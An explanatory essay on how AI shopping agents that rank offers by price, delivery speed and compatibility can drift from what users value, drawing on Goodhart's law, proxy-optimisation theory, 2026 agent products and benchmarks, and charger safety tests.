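# How shopping agents that optimise price, speed and compatibility drift from what their users value

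## What a shopping agent does and why its measures can mislead it

A shopping agent is software that chooses or buys goods for someone. It compares sellers' products on things it can measure, mainly price, delivery time and whether a part fits. These measures only approximate what the buyer wants, so a purchase can satisfy all of them and still be a bad one.

Suppose a laptop charger fails on a Tuesday, and its owner asks an agent for a replacement that costs under $30, arrives by Friday and fits the laptop. The agent buys one for $17 that fits and arrives on Thursday, but it stops working after five weeks, and the seller accepts returns for only fourteen days. The purchase met every condition in the request, but the owner would have paid $28 for a charger that lasted and now has to buy another one.

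### From request to purchase

An agent of this kind works in five steps. It reads the request and turns it into criteria, here a price ceiling, a date and a laptop model. It gathers offers, each of which is one product from one seller, with its price, delivery promise and terms. It then drops every offer that breaks a hard constraint, a condition that no other advantage can make up for. For example, it rejects a charger with the wrong plug at any price. It scores the remaining offers. Finally, it buys the highest-scoring offer or shows it to the user for approval.

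An agent can score offers with a simple formula. It might start each offer at 100 points, take off one point per dollar and two per day of waiting, and pick the highest total. The $17 charger, two days away, gets 79. A sturdier one at $28 that arrives the next day gets 70. An agent built on a language model may not use an explicit formula, but if it weighs the same listings by the same criteria, it will tend to pick the $17 charger too.

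That arithmetic is correct. The problem began with the owner's request, which left out durability and return terms, as most people's requests would. Each of these is an omitted attribute, something the user cares about that the score does not count. The agent maximises the score as a proxy for true value, which is how good the offer is for this user when everything they care about is counted.

The gap between the chosen offer's proxy score and its true value depends partly on optimisation strength, which is how strongly the agent selects on the proxy. Taking the best of five thousand offers is much stronger selection than taking the best of five. Drift is the widening of this gap as selection gets stronger. It can be harmless, since the true value of the chosen offers may still rise, only more slowly than their proxy scores. Drift becomes harmful when true value starts to fall as selection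 gets stronger, so that the user would have done better with an agent that searched less.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, and each chose the measure of it that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalled in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, lists his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to the law. The better-known wording, "When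 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article on the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The law therefore does not explain why a measure fails, which a designer needs to know to choose a remedy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, which often occur together.

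Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so a very high score probably reflects both a good offer and an error in its favour. An agent that ranks 200 sellers by promised delivery date will often pick one whose estimate was too optimistic. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. In their model, though, offers above a higher cut-off still have higher true value on average, so the drift does no harm.

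In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a measure leads to extreme cases where its usual relationship to what the user values no longer holds. A $20 charger may be cheaper than a $40 one only because the seller takes a thinner margin, but a $4 charger may be cheap because the maker left out the safety circuit.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Sellers that deliver fast may also tend to run their businesses well, which would make speed some evidence of good service. But if an agent pays for express delivery from a careless seller, it gets an earlier delivery date without getting better service.

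Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. Sellers who learn that agents rank by item price can cut that price and recover the money through a handling fee, much as computer-parts retailers did on the price-comparison site Pricewatch.

The four call for different responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because an agent that knows how noisy its measure is can discount high scores. This can be true even though the effect is unavoidable. If every offer's score is equally noisy, discounting gives the agent a realistic expectation of what it is buying but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others, for instance when one seller has three past deliveries and another has three thousand. *Embedded Agency* rates extremal failures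 as harder to anticipate, because the change is sharp and happens outside the range in which anyone has checked the measure.

### Agents on sale in late 2026

Most well-known products track prices and prepare a purchase, then ask the user before buying. Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) describes a cart that works across retailers, looks for price drops, shows price history and tells the user when an item is back in stock. If a user building a computer adds parts from several shops, the cart flags those that do not work together and suggests alternatives. It draws on a catalogue of more than 60 billion listings.

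Google also offers a checkout agent that waits for a target price. According to Google's help page, the user gets a notice when the price drops far enough, reviews the purchase and taps a button to let the agent buy. The tracked price appears to leave out shipping and taxes, so it differs from the landed price the user pays, which is the item price plus shipping, taxes and every compulsory fee.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced on November 13 that the company's agents can pay for goods, at first for US Pro subscribers. Every purchase requires a security check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

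Both companies plan to let agents do more of the buying. Google's payment protocol for agents, AP2, lets a user specify brands, products and a spending limit, and the agent buys only if an offer meets those criteria. Google said in May that it would start adding the protocol to its own products within months. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). The charger would have passed any of these limits, because a spending cap or a product category doesn't account for how long a product lasts.

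A shopping agent is also limited to the shops that let it in. Retailers disagree about whether to do so, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). An outside agent's "best offer" is therefore the best one outside Amazon's store. Amazon's own shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales last year, according to the consulting firm Kearney, cited in Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026).

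Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. Trust looks lower still for purchases made without the user's approval, which one in ten consumers trust agents to complete, according to Accenture research cited in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (Hale, 2026). *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most users still verify a recommendation before they buy, especially for costly or health-related goods. Their caution seems reasonable, since only 57% of shopping trips in Visa's test of 22 agents ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain & Co. analysis that Wahba also cites, though that traffic is growing several-fold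 a year.

The evidence on holiday shopping is more negative. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans said they did not plan to use AI tools for it this year, up from 49% in 2025. The bank asked the question the same way both years, but the survey covers only what people planned to do. Gifts are also an unusual case. Among those who did not plan to use AI, 37% said it takes away the personal aspect of giving, and 26% said they distrust its recommendations. For the larger group, part of a gift's value is that the giver chose it, and an agent removes that part however well it scores the offers. Only 17% of respondents planned to use AI to compare prices or deals, the job these agents seem best suited to.

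### The case for delegating the search

The economists' argument for shopping agents starts from transaction costs, the effort and expense of learning prices, comparing terms, negotiating and checking that the seller delivers. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that agents can do much of this work at very low marginal cost. A person looks at a handful of listings and falls back on rules of thumb, such as choosing a familiar brand. An agent can read every review, compare every attribute and keep watching for a better price long after a person would have given up. By drawing on millions of past transactions, an agent could also close the knowledge gap between someone who buys a house once a decade and the professionals they face, who trade every day.

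An agent also doesn't have to choose better than its user to be useful. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people want the result, and may sensibly accept a decision of equal or even somewhat lower quality if it takes them almost no effort. Some purchases would not happen without the agent because the search would take too long, as with a discontinued dishwasher hinge that one of forty small dealers might still have in stock. On this view, the $17 charger should be compared with whatever its owner would have bought in ten distracted minutes, which might have been the same charger at $22.

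This is a strong argument, and for a part with an exact specification it may settle the matter. It weakens as the things a user cares about multiply. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a home seller, who mostly trades price against speed, with a home buyer, who may care about dozens of things from the commute to the style of the house. With that many dimensions, small errors in what the user reports can propagate. The user may be unable to state the preferences fully, and the agent may misread the ones it gets. The chapter leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. (One of its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, as the chapter discloses.)

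Exhaustive search is the main benefit of a shopping agent, but it also adds to the risk, because searching exhaustively on a proxy optimises strongly for that proxy. An agent that compares five thousand chargers where a person compares six will find better bargains, but it is also far more likely to find the $4 charger.

### When acting on a proxy goes wrong

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when this kind of optimisation does damage. Neth accepts the use of proxies, because true value is often too complicated to measure and people still have to make decisions. A well-built proxy can be "locally valid", meaning that raising it near the starting point also raises true value. Neth objects to maximising a fixed proxy without limit.

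Neth uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. A state of the world has several features, all desirable, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each feature has a lower bound. The proxy includes only some of the features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted feature and use the freed resources to increase an included one, raising the proxy further.

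Neth's numerical example, which uses happiness and beauty, also applies to a power bank whose maker splits a budget between capacity, x, and durability, y. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best design has both at about 3.32, for a true value of 6.64. A design with x = y = 3 is worth 6 and leaves some budget unspent. Spending the rest on capacity raises true value to nearly 6.6. After that, every gain in capacity requires a cut in durability, until durability reaches zero and capacity and true value are both 4.25. The loss stops there because durability cannot fall any further. If the design instead starts at x = y = 2, worth 4, the same end point is a small improvement.

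So the theorem alone does not show that maximising a proxy does harm, and Neth supplies two conditions under which it does:

- Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable state keeps at least one uncounted feature above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- Actual Balance holds if some uncounted feature is above its lower bound today and every achievable state with that feature at the bound is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

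The power bank meets Minimal Balance from either starting point, but it meets Actual Balance only from the better one. A buyer whose current options are already shoddy has less to lose from a crude agent than one whose usual shop is decent.

The model fits shopping imperfectly because it optimises by moving resources between features, as a manufacturer does, whereas a shopping agent picks from existing offers. Among thirty power banks, the one with the most capacity will rarely be the least durable design anyone could build. The result applies more closely to a whole market in which manufacturers design products to rank well with agents. The result also describes where optimisation ends up but not how fast it gets there, a limit Neth acknowledges.

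Neth finds every remedy incomplete. Replacing the proxy as conditions change can work in theory, but the proof assumes that someone can measure every feature, which would make a proxy largely unnecessary. Using several proxies at once helps, except with features that all of them miss. The most practical proposal is to optimise until true value starts to fall, then stop and build a better proxy, which fits Neth's remark that proxies "might be okay if you don't optimize too hard". But someone has to notice the fall, and Neth warns that the effects on true value may come late. The charger's owner learned of them after five weeks, three weeks after the return period had ended.

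## Writing the objective: what price, speed and compatibility count and leave out

To write an objective for a shopping agent, a developer has to turn "cheap", "fast" and "compatible" into quantities that software can read from a listing. Each word has a narrow meaning that is easy to measure. Wider meanings are closer to what users value, but measuring them takes information that the listing may not contain.

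### Price: item, landed or expected cost

Almost every listing shows an item price, but a user who sets a budget usually means the total including tax and shipping, which an agent often can't work out before checkout. In October 2026, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026, *Get In, Decide, Prove*) checked one offer from each of 330 online merchants. They tested an order for a single item sent to a New York ZIP code, with a budget 25% above the displayed price. A simple web client that identified itself as a bot could determine the total at only 18 merchants. At 178, the pages did not give enough information to determine it, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. At the rest, the client could not find or read the page, or the scoring rules were inconclusive.

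That count is strict and probably understates what a capable agent could do. A page that says tax applies but gives no rate fails the check, although an agent that knows the delivery address could look the rate up. Shipping is harder to fill in, since each seller sets its own charge. The researchers, who work for Evolutionairy AI, also had an AI model audit a sample of the verdicts on prices, delivery and returns. The model agreed with only 57% of the failures. In most of the other cases, the rules had missed terms that the page did state.

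The objective therefore needs a rule for missing fees. If the agent counts an unstated fee as zero, it rewards the Pricewatch tactic of moving part of the price into fees. If it rejects every offer without a stated total, it may have few merchants left. It can also use an upper bound, since an offer whose highest plausible total is within budget passes the budget check without an exact figure. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues likewise accept a finite bound in place of an exact total.

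Agents sometimes go over budget. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on the open web in *AgenticShop* and found that over-budget recommendations made up about 70% of their failures on users' price preferences. They suggest this happened because prices differed between variants of a product, and because the systems struggled to add up base price, shipping, tax and discounts for requests such as "under $50 including shipping".

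Even a correct landed price leaves out what happens if the product breaks. Expected cost adds it:

expected cost = landed price + (chance of failure × cost of a failure)

In an invented example, four laptop chargers all have the right plug, and a failure within a year costs the user $60, including the replacement and lost time.

| Charger | Item price | Shipping | Landed price | Chance of failing within a year | Expected cost |
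|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9 | $8 | $17 | 40% | $41.00 |
| B | $14 | free | $14 | 25% | $29.00 |
| C | $22 | free | $22 | 8% | $26.80 |
| D | $35 | free | $35 | 3% | $36.80 |

An agent that ranks by item price buys A. Ranking by landed price gives B, and ranking by expected cost gives C.

A is a poor choice by any measure except item price, because it costs more than B once shipping is included and also fails more often. C is better than B only if a failure costs the user more than about $47, so B suits someone with a spare charger. D becomes the best buy once a failure costs more than $260, as it might for someone leaving for a month of fieldwork. Small errors in the failure rates can also change the ranking. If B's true rate is 21% instead of 25%, its expected cost falls to $26.60 and it beats C. Few agents will have enough data on a particular charger to tell those two rates apart.

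Even a rough estimate of the failure rate helps. A has a higher expected cost than C at any failure rate above about 16%, so an agent that knows only that A's maker has a bad record can avoid the worst purchase. I expect most of the benefit of using expected cost to come from ruling out offers like A, rather than from close comparisons like B against C.

### Speed: promised or actual arrival

Before a purchase, the agent can see at most a promised delivery date, and sometimes it can't see one at all. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues count a delivery promise as usable if the merchant states a window for the buyer's destination. One merchant in their pilot gave no estimate until the buyer began the order process, which its site blocks bots from using.

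A promised delivery date is also weak evidence of when a parcel will arrive. Their paper distinguishes between the records that could settle a dispute over a purchase. An independent capture of the page can prove that the merchant displayed certain terms, but "never that the terms are true or were honored". A carrier's scan can prove when a parcel arrived, but it exists only after the purchase, so an agent deciding what to buy has to estimate the arrival date from other evidence, such as the seller's earlier deliveries.

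In the same invented example, suppose the user orders on Tuesday and needs the charger by Friday. A's seller promises Thursday, but the parcel comes the following Monday. B's seller promises Friday and delivers on Friday. If the agent adds $2 to the item price for each day of waiting, A totals $13 and B totals $20 on the promised dates. On the actual dates A totals $21, so B ranks first even with A's shipping fee still left out.

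A hard constraint on the promised date doesn't solve this. A passes the Friday test, while a seller who honestly quotes Saturday fails it.

Charging a fixed amount per day of waiting also misrepresents a deadline. This user needs the charger by Friday and gains nothing from getting it on Wednesday, yet at $2 a day the agent would pay up to $4 extra for the earlier delivery. An agent could treat lateness as it treats breakage, multiplying the chance of missing Friday by what a late charger would cost the user and adding the result to the price. If A has a 30% chance of being late and a late charger would cost the user $40, the agent would add $12 to A's price when comparing options.

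### Compatibility: matching, working fully or working safely

Many designers will make compatibility a yes-or-no filter because it looks like a plain fact. In the narrowest sense, a product is compatible if its listed specification matches the request. For example, it has the right connector, the right voltage, or the user's laptop on its list of supported models.

A product can match in this sense and still work badly. The news site heise online's *Notebooks will be required to charge via USB-C* notes that a simple 20-watt adapter is not enough for a laptop, which needs 45 to 100 watts depending on the model. Both use the same connector. Even with a matching connector and a high wattage, charging may be slow if the charger and the device use different protocols. Android Authority, a technology site, reports that the Xiaomi 15 phone can charge at 90 watts with the maker's own charger but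 draws only about 27 watts from an ordinary charger that uses USB Power Delivery, the common fast-charging standard. A full charge then takes 75 minutes instead of 40 to 45. This hardly matters for a phone that charges overnight, which is a reason to let the user trade performance against price.

Official standards reduce the problem but don't remove it. Since April 2026, EU law has required new laptops with wired charging to support charging through USB-C. The European Commission's report *Market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026) warns that devices with a USB-C socket may still have trouble with a common charger, because some products do not fully follow the USB specifications. It cites a study of products such as drones and game controllers, in which more than 60% of owners had difficulty at least once when using a charger other than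 the one supplied. The figure does not cover laptops, and it includes owners who had difficulty only once. Even so, a matching connector leaves some doubt about whether a device will charge.

Safety is a further requirement, and a product that fits a device can still be dangerous. CPSC (2024), the US product-safety regulator, warned that "universal" chargers for e-bikes and scooters may fit a device but be incompatible with its battery. It had received 156 reports of fires and overheating involving such chargers in under seventeen months. In Britain, the government's *Product Safety Report* (2025) describes a 65-watt USB-C laptop charger on eBay, listed as suitable for Apple, Lenovo, Samsung and Acer machines. The charger had a badly built transformer and a counterfeit plug, and the report judged the fire risk serious. It would still have matched an agent's search for a 65-watt USB-C charger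 that fits a Lenovo laptop.

Laboratory tests suggest that such chargers are common in some parts of the market. The British consumer organisation Which? bought 15 phone chargers from online marketplaces for *Phone chargers sold on Amazon Haul, B&Q and eBay can electrocute* (2026). Nine could give the user an electric shock, and eight of those also posed a risk of fire and explosion. Hungary's consumer authority, NATCP (2026), tested 92 types of USB charger, and 74 failed. Failure rates in the three previous years were 85% to 92%. Consumer NZ found serious electrical failures in 17 of 54 chargers.

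These samples are not random, so the rates don't show how likely a typical charger is to be dangerous. Which? bought only from marketplace sellers, and NATCP chose chargers because so many had failed before, although its inspectors also visited ordinary electronics shops. Still, an agent cannot assume that a charger is safe just because a shop sells it.

Price doesn't reliably indicate safety either. In the Which? test, chargers at £1.30, £2.10 and £2.80 failed, but two at £2.99 and £3.99 passed the electrical tests, and others at around £10 to £12 were dangerous. A rule excluding everything under £5 would have rejected the two cheap ones that passed and kept at least five of the nine unsafe ones. The marketplace is also a poor guide. All four chargers from Temu and Shein passed Which?'s electrical tests, but Consumer NZ found moderately severe electrical failures in most of those it bought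 from the same two platforms.

NATCP says these defects show up only under laboratory conditions, so no attribute in a listing can reveal them directly. Some makers also fake the signs of quality that a buyer can check. Which? found modelling clay inside two of the chargers and a metal weight in a third, apparently to make them feel more solid.

Brand was the best available sign of a safe charger in these tests. All the chargers Which? tested from well-known brands passed, but one of the nine dangerous chargers was a fake with an Apple logo. A safety constraint should cover the seller as well as the brand, for instance by accepting a branded charger only from the maker or an authorised retailer. This will exclude some safe and cheap products, but I think it's worth it because the buyer can't test for the defect and a fire could cost far more than any saving.

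### Hard constraints and weighted scores

After defining the criteria, the designer has to combine them. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a measure of the offer, such as its price or its days of waiting, and each w is the weight on that measure. Only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, and each ratio is a rate of exchange between two measures. In the score that ranked the $17 charger first, price had a weight of −1 and waiting a weight of −2, so a day of waiting counted as much as $2.

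*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) sets out the standard economic model, in which a consumer chooses whatever gives the most utility at a total cost within their income. Good features can make up for bad ones, but the budget is a fixed limit. Willingness to pay is the price at which a consumer is indifferent between buying something and going without it. It gives the right exchange rate between price and speed, so the weight on a day of waiting should equal what this user would pay to save a day. That may be $2 for a spare charger and $50 for the only one in the house. Agents do not observe these values. They infer them from prompts, past behaviour and other information about the user, as Reusens and colleagues point out.

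In a weighted sum, enough of one thing can make up for a lack of another. If a reliable safety record adds ten points and each dollar of price subtracts one point, an otherwise equal charger without such a record ranks first whenever it is more than $10 cheaper. A safety bonus larger than the widest possible price gap would prevent this, but it would then work as a hard constraint, and writing it as one is clearer.

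Hard constraints have the opposite fault. A $30 ceiling excludes a charger at $30.50 however good it is, and ten reasonable constraints together may leave nothing to buy. Hard constraints suit absolute requirements, such as the correct voltage or protection against fire. When a user would accept a little less for a lower price, a weight represents that preference better. People often state such preferences as limits, so "under $30" may really mean "around $30, unless there is a good reason".

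A constraint also needs a rule for missing information. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues rate each condition as determinate if the page settles it, indeterminate if the page does not, or unknown if the agent could not read the page. In one case, a resort's website did not settle the total price but stated a cancellation rule that the buyer could not accept, so the agent could reject the offer without finding the total. An agent can save work by first checking the conditions most likely to rule an offer out.

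Rescaling is a less obvious source of error. Designers often convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 across the offers found, to make dollars and days comparable. With prices between $9 and $35, the $8 difference between chargers B and C becomes 0.31. If the results also include a $109 charger, the same $8 becomes only 0.08. Reliability then counts nearly four times as much relative to price, though the user's wishes have not changed. Designers can avoid this by expressing every measure in dollars.

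When a budget covers several items, the agent cannot check it one product at a time. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) gives the example of furnishing a room for at most $1,000 with the highest total rating. An agent that clicked through web pages picked items one by one until it had overspent, then stopped. Another agent gathered the candidates first and wrote a short program to compare whole combinations, which kept it within budget. *MemoryArena* (2026) sets a similar task with compatibility rules and a $220 limit, where the agent must choose the highest-rated product among those that fit. In both tasks the agent maximises ratings, which average other customers' opinions and are a proxy for what the user values.

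### From WebShop to the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

A benchmark for shopping agents needs an objective too, and developers may well tune their agents to it. An early and influential one was WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, gave agents written requests and scored each purchase with this formula:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price point) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

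The price score is 1 if the item costs no more than the user's limit and 0 otherwise. The type match lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, so an agent gets little credit for choosing butter when the user asked for plant-based meat, even if both are "cruelty-free".

One request was for black-and-blue sneakers, good in rain, with soft soles, for under $90. A product can earn four points, one each for rain protection, soft soles, the colour option and a price within the limit. If the product type fully matches, a $200 pair that meets every request except price scores 0.75. Pairs at $40 and $89 that meet every request both score 1, because going further below the price limit adds nothing. Delivery and return terms don't affect the score. Yao and colleagues also drew the attributes from product titles and descriptions, so a shoe can earn the waterproof point because its seller calls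 it waterproof.

"WebShop: Towards Scalable Real-World Web Interaction with Grounded Language Agents" (2022) reported that its best agent earned an average reward of 62.4 out of 100 but a perfect reward on 29% of its tasks. The average gave partial credit for purchases that met only some of the requirements, so it made the agent look far more dependable than it was.

Later benchmarks changed both what they count and how they combine it. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their scoring rules are of more lasting interest than their results. *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) built four simulated electronics shops and asked agents, among other tasks, to find the cheapest offer of a product or every processor that fits a given motherboard. An answer counts as complete only if it contains every correct offer and no others. The best agent completed 63% of the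 cheapest-product tasks. This is a stricter test of price than WebShop's ceiling, but the benchmark appears to use the listed price, in which case charger A would be the correct answer.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, instead check the final amount payable, after coupons and including delivery fees. Their 291 tasks require whole baskets of products that work together. Some budgets are a range, and a basket fails if it costs too little or too much, because a user who asks to spend around a certain sum may want a certain quality. An agent succeeds only if it passes every test of the basket, the coupons, the budget and the written answer. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed each of the four main groups of tests at least 83% of the time but passed all four in only 61% of tasks. Two of those groups grade how the agent explained its plan, so the baskets themselves were probably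 right in more than 61% of tasks.

Kim and colleagues instead derive a checklist from each user's purchases and reviews, and score the share of items that the recommended products meet. The checklist covers brand, price, reviews, function, appearance and terms such as shipping. The best systems scored about 38%. The checklist includes attributes that WebShop leaves out, but every item has equal weight, so a product can make up for exceeding the budget by having the right colour. The checklist also only estimates what the user values. When a language model used the checklists to choose between two products that a user had already rated, it picked the higher-rated one 81% of the time.

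*EComAgentBench* (2026) leaves out part of the request, and the agent learns a hidden requirement only if it asks the right question. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measures how agents' choices change when the offers change, and has no correct answers.

*ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing the problem of the dangerous charger. Experts wrote some of its questions with unstated requirements, such as durability and long-term maintenance, and another 48 contain a safety trap, such as a use of a product that would injure someone. The benchmark scores these traps separately, so an agent cannot offset a missed hazard by finding a better product. Human experts handled 77% of the traps correctly, compared with 38% for the best AI system. GPT-5's results varied by about five percentage points between runs.

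## Estimating the drift when the agent compares more offers

In a simple case, a short calculation gives the true value that a shopping agent gains or loses by comparing more offers. The case has a fixed catalogue, so sellers do not react to the agent. The agent ranks offers by price alone, but the user also cares about one attribute that the agent ignores, such as durability.

### The cheapest of n offers

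Let P be an offer's cheapness, meaning how far its price lies below the average, and let Q be its quality on the omitted attribute. The unit for both is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. Assume that P and Q each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume also that they are jointly normal with a correlation of −r, so that cheaper offers tend to be worse. True value is then

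V = P + bQ

where b is the weight the user puts on quality relative to price. If charger prices have a standard deviation of $8, b = 1.5 means that the user would pay $12 for one more standard deviation of durability. The average offer has V = 0, which is also what a random pick would give on average.

The agent takes the offer with the highest P. Its expected cheapness is m(n), the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. To find the quality that comes with it, split Q into a part that moves with price and a part that does not:

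Q = −rP + e

The remainder e has mean zero and is independent of price. The agent sees only prices, so its choice favours neither high nor low values of e, and the expected quality of the chosen offer is −r × m(n). Putting this into the formula for V gives

expected true value = m(n) − br × m(n) = (1 − br) × m(n)

*Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) gives the general form of this step and credits it to David and Galambos.

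m(n) has no exact general formula, but good approximations exist. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for up to 200 draws, giving 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For larger catalogues, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for 1,000 offers.

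An agent that could see true value would do better. V has a standard deviation of √(1 + b² − 2br), so the best of n offers has an expected true value of that number times m(n). With r = 0.5, the two agents compare as follows:

| Offers compared | Cheapest offer, b = 1.5 | Best offer, b = 1.5 | Cheapest offer, b = 3 | Best offer, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 2.04 | −0.77 | 4.07 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 3.32 | −1.25 | 6.63 |
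| 1,000 | 0.81 | 4.29 | −1.62 | 8.58 |

With b = 1.5, a wider search helps only a little. At $8 per standard deviation, the cheapest of 1,000 chargers is worth about $6.50 more to this user than a random one, while the best of the 1,000 would be worth $34 more. With b = 3, the user cares twice as much about durability, so the cheapest of 1,000 chargers is worth $13 less than a random one, and the loss grows with every offer added.

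When b = 1.5, the agent gets 19% of the attainable gain however many offers it compares. That share equals the correlation between cheapness and true value, so in this model a designer who can estimate the correlation from a sample of offers also knows the share.

The gap between P and V averages br × m(n), so drift occurs whenever cheaper goods tend to be worse and the user cares about quality at all.

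### When a wider search does harm

Expected true value falls as the search widens if br is greater than 1, which means that the quality a buyer typically gives up for each dollar saved is worth more than a dollar to them. The product br is the slope of a line fitted through the catalogue, with the money value of the omitted quality plotted against price, so a designer can estimate it without separate figures for b and r. The agent should keep looking for cheaper chargers if those that cost $1 less tend to bring 60 cents' worth of extra breakage and trouble, but it would do better to pick at random if they tend to bring $1.40 worth.

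The slope differs between users because b depends on how much each person would lose from poor quality, while r is a property of the catalogue.

Most of the effect comes early in the search. The expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, and the first twelve offers produce half the effect of comparing a thousand. An agent with br above 1 that stops at 100 offers instead of 1,000 avoids less than a quarter of the loss. Duplicates weaken the effect further, since twenty sellers listing the same charger at similar prices add much less than twenty independent draws.

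Users may not notice the harm by looking at their own purchases, because the quality of a single offer varies widely around what its price predicts. With b = 3 and 100 offers, nearly a third of the agent's purchases would still be better than an average offer, even though its purchases are much worse on average. With b = 1.5, nearly a third would be worse than an average offer, even though the agent is helping.

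### Price and quality in product tests

Consumer magazines provide real estimates of r, because they test competing brands and publish prices alongside the results. Kirchler, Fischer and Hölzl (2010), in *Price and its Relation to Objective and Subjective Product Quality*, analysed 208 tests, most of them published between 2004 and 2007 in the Austrian magazine *Konsument*. The average correlation between price and expert-rated quality was 0.30, but it differed greatly between kinds of goods. Dividing 1 by each correlation gives the value of b above which buying the cheapest does harm:

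| Goods tested | Price–quality correlation | Harm if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and telephones | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Goods at €500 to €1,000 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Home and garden | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| All tests | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| Food and beverages | 0.07 | 14 |
| Goods under €10 | −0.01 | no value |

By this estimate, ranking by price is riskiest for electronics and fairly expensive goods, where higher-priced products tend to be better. For goods under €10, price is uncorrelated with quality, so choosing the cheapest doesn't lower quality on average.

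For many goods, a typical buyer's b is probably below these thresholds. Consumer NZ's *Product tests find that lower price doesn't always equal lower quality* (2021) reports that the best of 47 vacuum cleaners scored 85% and cost $1,595, while another scored 80% and cost $529. A user would regret buying the cheaper one only if they valued the extra five percentage points at more than $1,000.

The Austrian figures are only a rough guide to any particular search. Figures for single tests ranged from −0.89 to 1.00, partly because a typical test covered only about eleven brands. The ratings also leave out design and prestige, as Kirchler and colleagues note, and some users care about both. The magazine tested established brands, whereas an agent may search listings from little-known sellers.

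The result for cheap goods is also compatible with the charger tests by Which? and others, which found that some cheap chargers could start a fire. The correlation describes how quality changes with price across a whole category, and a few very bad offers hardly affect it. An agent that buys the lowest-priced offer is more likely to buy one of them than you would expect from the correlation.

### Heavy tails

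The normal curve makes very large deviations extremely rare, so the calculation so far effectively rules out offers whose scores are wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when such offers exist. They write the measure as the goal plus a gap, and for most of their results they assume that the gap is independent of the goal. They ask whether a higher measure still goes with a higher goal among the options with the highest measure, say the top 1%. This depends on the gap's tail, meaning how quickly the probability of a gap falls as its size grows.

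If the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, the correlation among the top options fades extremely slowly, and optimising remains worthwhile. If the goal has an upper limit and the gap follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail than the normal, the goal rises and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation is useless but does no damage.

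Their strong Goodhart's law describes the harmful case, in which the gap follows a power law. Doubling the size of a gap then divides its probability by a roughly constant factor, so huge gaps remain possible. If the goal is bounded, its expected value rises at first as the cut-off increases, then falls sharply to the average of all the options, which is what choosing at random would give. This happens because once the cut-off exceeds the goal's highest possible value, only options with a huge gap get through, and since the gap is independent of the goal, these options are no better than average.

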